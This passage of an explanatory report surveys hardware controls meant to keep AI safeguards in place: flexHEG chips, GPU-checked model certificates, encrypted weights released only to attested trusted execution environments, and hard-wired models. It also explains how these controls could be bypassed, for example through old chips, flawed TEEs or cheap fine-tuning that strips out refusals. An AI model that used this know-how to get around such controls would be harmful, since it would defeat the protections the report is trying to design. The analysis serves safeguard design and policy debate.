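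New chips would also take years to displace old ones. Petrie and Aarne estimate that adding flexHEG to all the leading chip designs would take one to four years, and that older chips would remain useful for developing frontier models for another 2.7 to 3.9 years. If manufacturers had started in April 2025, when their report appeared, the change would be complete between early 2029 and early 2033. But a chip too slow for frontier development can still run or fine-tune an existing model, so someone trying to remove a safeguard could use older chips for much longer. Safeguards added to the network cards or internal software of existing machines would be quicker to introduce but easier to defeat.

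The 2025 reports mention one prototype, which measures a chip's power use. In *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, Ammann and Dalrymple, who also worked on the flexHEG overview, ask for a three-year programme costing about $30 million to develop a mature prototype that industry could take further. They argue that companies could then export models that run only on guaranteed hardware and keep their safety features wherever customers use them.

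### Safety certificates for models

A forum post from 2026, *What If We Enforced AI Model Safety At the Level Of GPUs?*, proposes that a GPU should load a model only if it has a valid safety certificate. It compares this to the web, where independent authorities issue certificates to sites that encrypt their traffic.

The post's author raises most of the objections. Nobody can reliably establish that a model is safe, so the author suggests certifying only that it is the unaltered version its developer released. GPUs would then reject copies whose refusals had been removed, but also harmless fine-tuned versions, so the author would apply the requirement only to the most powerful models.

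A certificate for the main model would not make anyone run a separate safety filter alongside it. A certificate for an unaltered copy would also not cover the compressed versions that many people run, which store each weight with fewer digits. Each of those versions would need its own certificate.

The proposal would put the check in CUDA, Nvidia's software for running programs on its GPUs. New GPUs tend to need recent versions of CUDA, so their owners could not easily go back to a version without the check. Older GPUs could still run a new model, though less efficiently. CUDA also runs on a machine that the recipient controls.

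One commenter would prefer to build the check into the chip, as Apple does to stop its devices running software it has not signed. The commenter also cites an expert's view that Nvidia's attestation features have probably had little testing and may contain flaws. A check in the chip would have to detect when someone is running a language model. Petrie and Aarne point out that a single chip in a large computation may appear to be doing ordinary matrix multiplication, which much scientific software also uses. The chip might have to require certificates for all such software or let some models run without them.

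The author reports building a proof of concept on AMD's SEV-SNP, a TEE for server processors, because outsiders cannot modify CUDA. The proof of concept therefore does not test enforcement by a GPU. The author thinks the commercial obstacles are larger than the technical ones, since Nvidia would have to limit what its customers can run. Whoever issued the certificates would decide which powerful models people could use on those GPUs.

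### Encrypted weights for approved machines

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) describes how a developer could let customers run a model on their own premises without letting them read it. The developer encrypts the weights and keeps the key in a key management system, a service that releases the key only under set conditions. The customer can hold the encrypted file but needs the key to use it. The exchange works as follows:

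1. The customer's machine starts an approved program inside a TEE, and the hardware computes a fingerprint of the program's code.
2. The program creates a temporary pair of keys. Anyone can encrypt a message with the public key, but only the program has the private key that decrypts it.
3. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the fingerprint and the public key, and the program sends it to the key management system.
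4. The key management system checks the signature and the fingerprint. If both are valid, it encrypts the key to the weights with the temporary public key and sends it back.
5. The program decrypts the key, and then the weights, inside the TEE.

The customer's other software carries these messages but cannot read the key. If the customer changed the program, its fingerprint would change, and the key management system would not release the key.

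The same mechanism could protect a safety filter. If the approved program passes every answer through a filter, a copy of the program without the filter cannot decrypt the model. The model then depends on the filter even though it does not need the filter to produce answers. Redaction alone does not create this dependence. Pattern Labs and Anthropic discuss how to keep models and data confidential, but not how to keep a filter in place. Petrie and colleagues list deployment that guarantees "the integrity of all model safeguards" as a research goal.

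The developer can keep the key in three places.

| Location of the key | Who else might decrypt the weights | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud company's key service | The cloud company, or someone who takes over the developer's account | The developer has to trust the cloud company |
| The developer's own server | Someone who breaks into that server | The developer has to build and connect the server securely |
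| Inside the TEE | Someone who breaks the TEE | Some TEEs have no permanent storage for a key |

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the security levels that the research institute RAND recommends for dangerous models effectively require the decryption key to stay inside the trusted execution environment (TEE). If the TEE is on the customer's premises, the customer physically possesses both the key and the encrypted weights.

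Researchers sometimes find serious flaws in TEEs, and as of early 2025 Nvidia did not claim that its version would withstand sophisticated physical tampering. Older chips do not undermine the scheme as long as the weights stay secret, because they cannot produce a valid attestation. But a customer who extracted the weights once could run them on any chip. The developer must also withdraw approval from old program versions found to have flaws, or an attacker could use one to extract the weights.

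Commercial products already contain many of the necessary parts. Amazon, Google and Microsoft offer TEEs to cloud customers, and Nvidia's H100 GPU includes one, although in early 2025 Nvidia supported it only within a single server. A commenter on the GPU proposal describes using Tinfoil, a service that runs open-weight models on attested Nvidia hardware. Tinfoil uses TEEs to hide customers' conversations from the company hosting the model. It does not need to hide the weights, which anyone can download and run elsewhere without the service's safeguards.

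Even with flawless hardware, distributing encrypted weights would not be an open release, because recipients would need the developer's permission to run, study or fine-tune the model. The developer could withdraw a faulty model by refusing further requests for the key, though a program that had already decrypted the weights might keep running until someone restarted it.

### Models fixed in silicon

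Ordinary AI chips load a model's weights from memory. A manufacturer can instead build one model's weights into the chip's circuits, an approach associated with the chip company Taalas. Software cannot change those circuits, so the chip's owner cannot fine-tune the model to stop refusing requests. The protection is weaker if the chip also has writable memory for small adjustments to the model.

If the developer also publishes the weights, a recipient can download them, fine-tune them and run the result on an ordinary GPU, so the hard-wired chip protects only the copy inside it. If the developer withholds them, the chip is a closed product that runs on the customer's premises. An owner with laboratory equipment might still be able to read the weights from the circuits, and the foundry receives the weights as part of the layout.

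A hard-wired model needs no key, so nobody can switch it off by withholding one. Nobody can correct its weights either, so if users discovered a prompt that got past the model's refusals, every chip already sold would keep that weakness. Hard-wiring the weights would not protect a separate safety filter if the filter ran on the computer that controls the chip.

### The case for hardware controls, and who would hold them

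In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026) argues that governments should put controls in hardware instead of restricting access to open models. Few countries can train advanced models. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which had GPUs. Open-weight models are one of the main ways for other countries to gain AI capacity. Gomes expects that restrictions would push people towards unmonitored providers and smuggled chips. Weights are easy to copy, like the encryption software that governments failed to contain in the 1990s, while chips are physical objects made by a few manufacturers.

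Gomes's evidence that restrictions displace risk is mostly indirect. It includes a smuggling network that moved at least $160 million worth of chips, and a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that staff were using prohibited AI tools. These cases show that people evade restrictions, but not that restricting open models would increase total harm.

Gomes proposes three initial rules. Hardware would log training runs above a set size, each of the most capable models would run only as an approved, attested copy, and machines that failed to report regularly would lose some of their capabilities. The logging rule would miss most attempts to remove safeguards. Gomes cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, undid a model's safety training, and criticises European regulation because such small changes fall below its thresholds. They would probably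 fall below the logging threshold too. The rule requiring approved copies would stop people from freely copying and running the most capable models, so those models would no longer be open in the usual sense.

Machines without an internet connection could check a licence locally and renew it from time to time. Gomes also accepts that older chips would stay in use for years, and compares this to the gradual phase-out of leaded petrol. The comparison fits some risks better than others, because each car that stopped using leaded petrol reduced pollution, whereas one person with an old chip can produce an unrestricted copy for everyone.

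Controls strong enough to restrain a hostile owner would also give power to whoever holds the keys. Petrie and colleagues describe chips that need a regularly renewed licence, so an authority could disable them by refusing to renew it. They consider this the only reliable kind of remote off switch, since an owner could block a shutdown command. Gomes warns that governments could use such controls to watch legitimate research, suppress competitors or deny computing power to political opponents. Even allied countries might avoid chips that another government could switch off.

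Both flexHEG's designers and Gomes would therefore require several parties to approve important decisions. For example, chips could accept a rule change only if three of five governments signed it, though any three could then impose rules on the other two. Gomes would add tamper-evident public records, expiry dates for the rules, and formal seats for civil society groups.

Petrie and colleagues argue that verification-only devices would give governments no new coercive power. Owners of such devices could still remove a safeguard if they did not need to prove that they had kept it.
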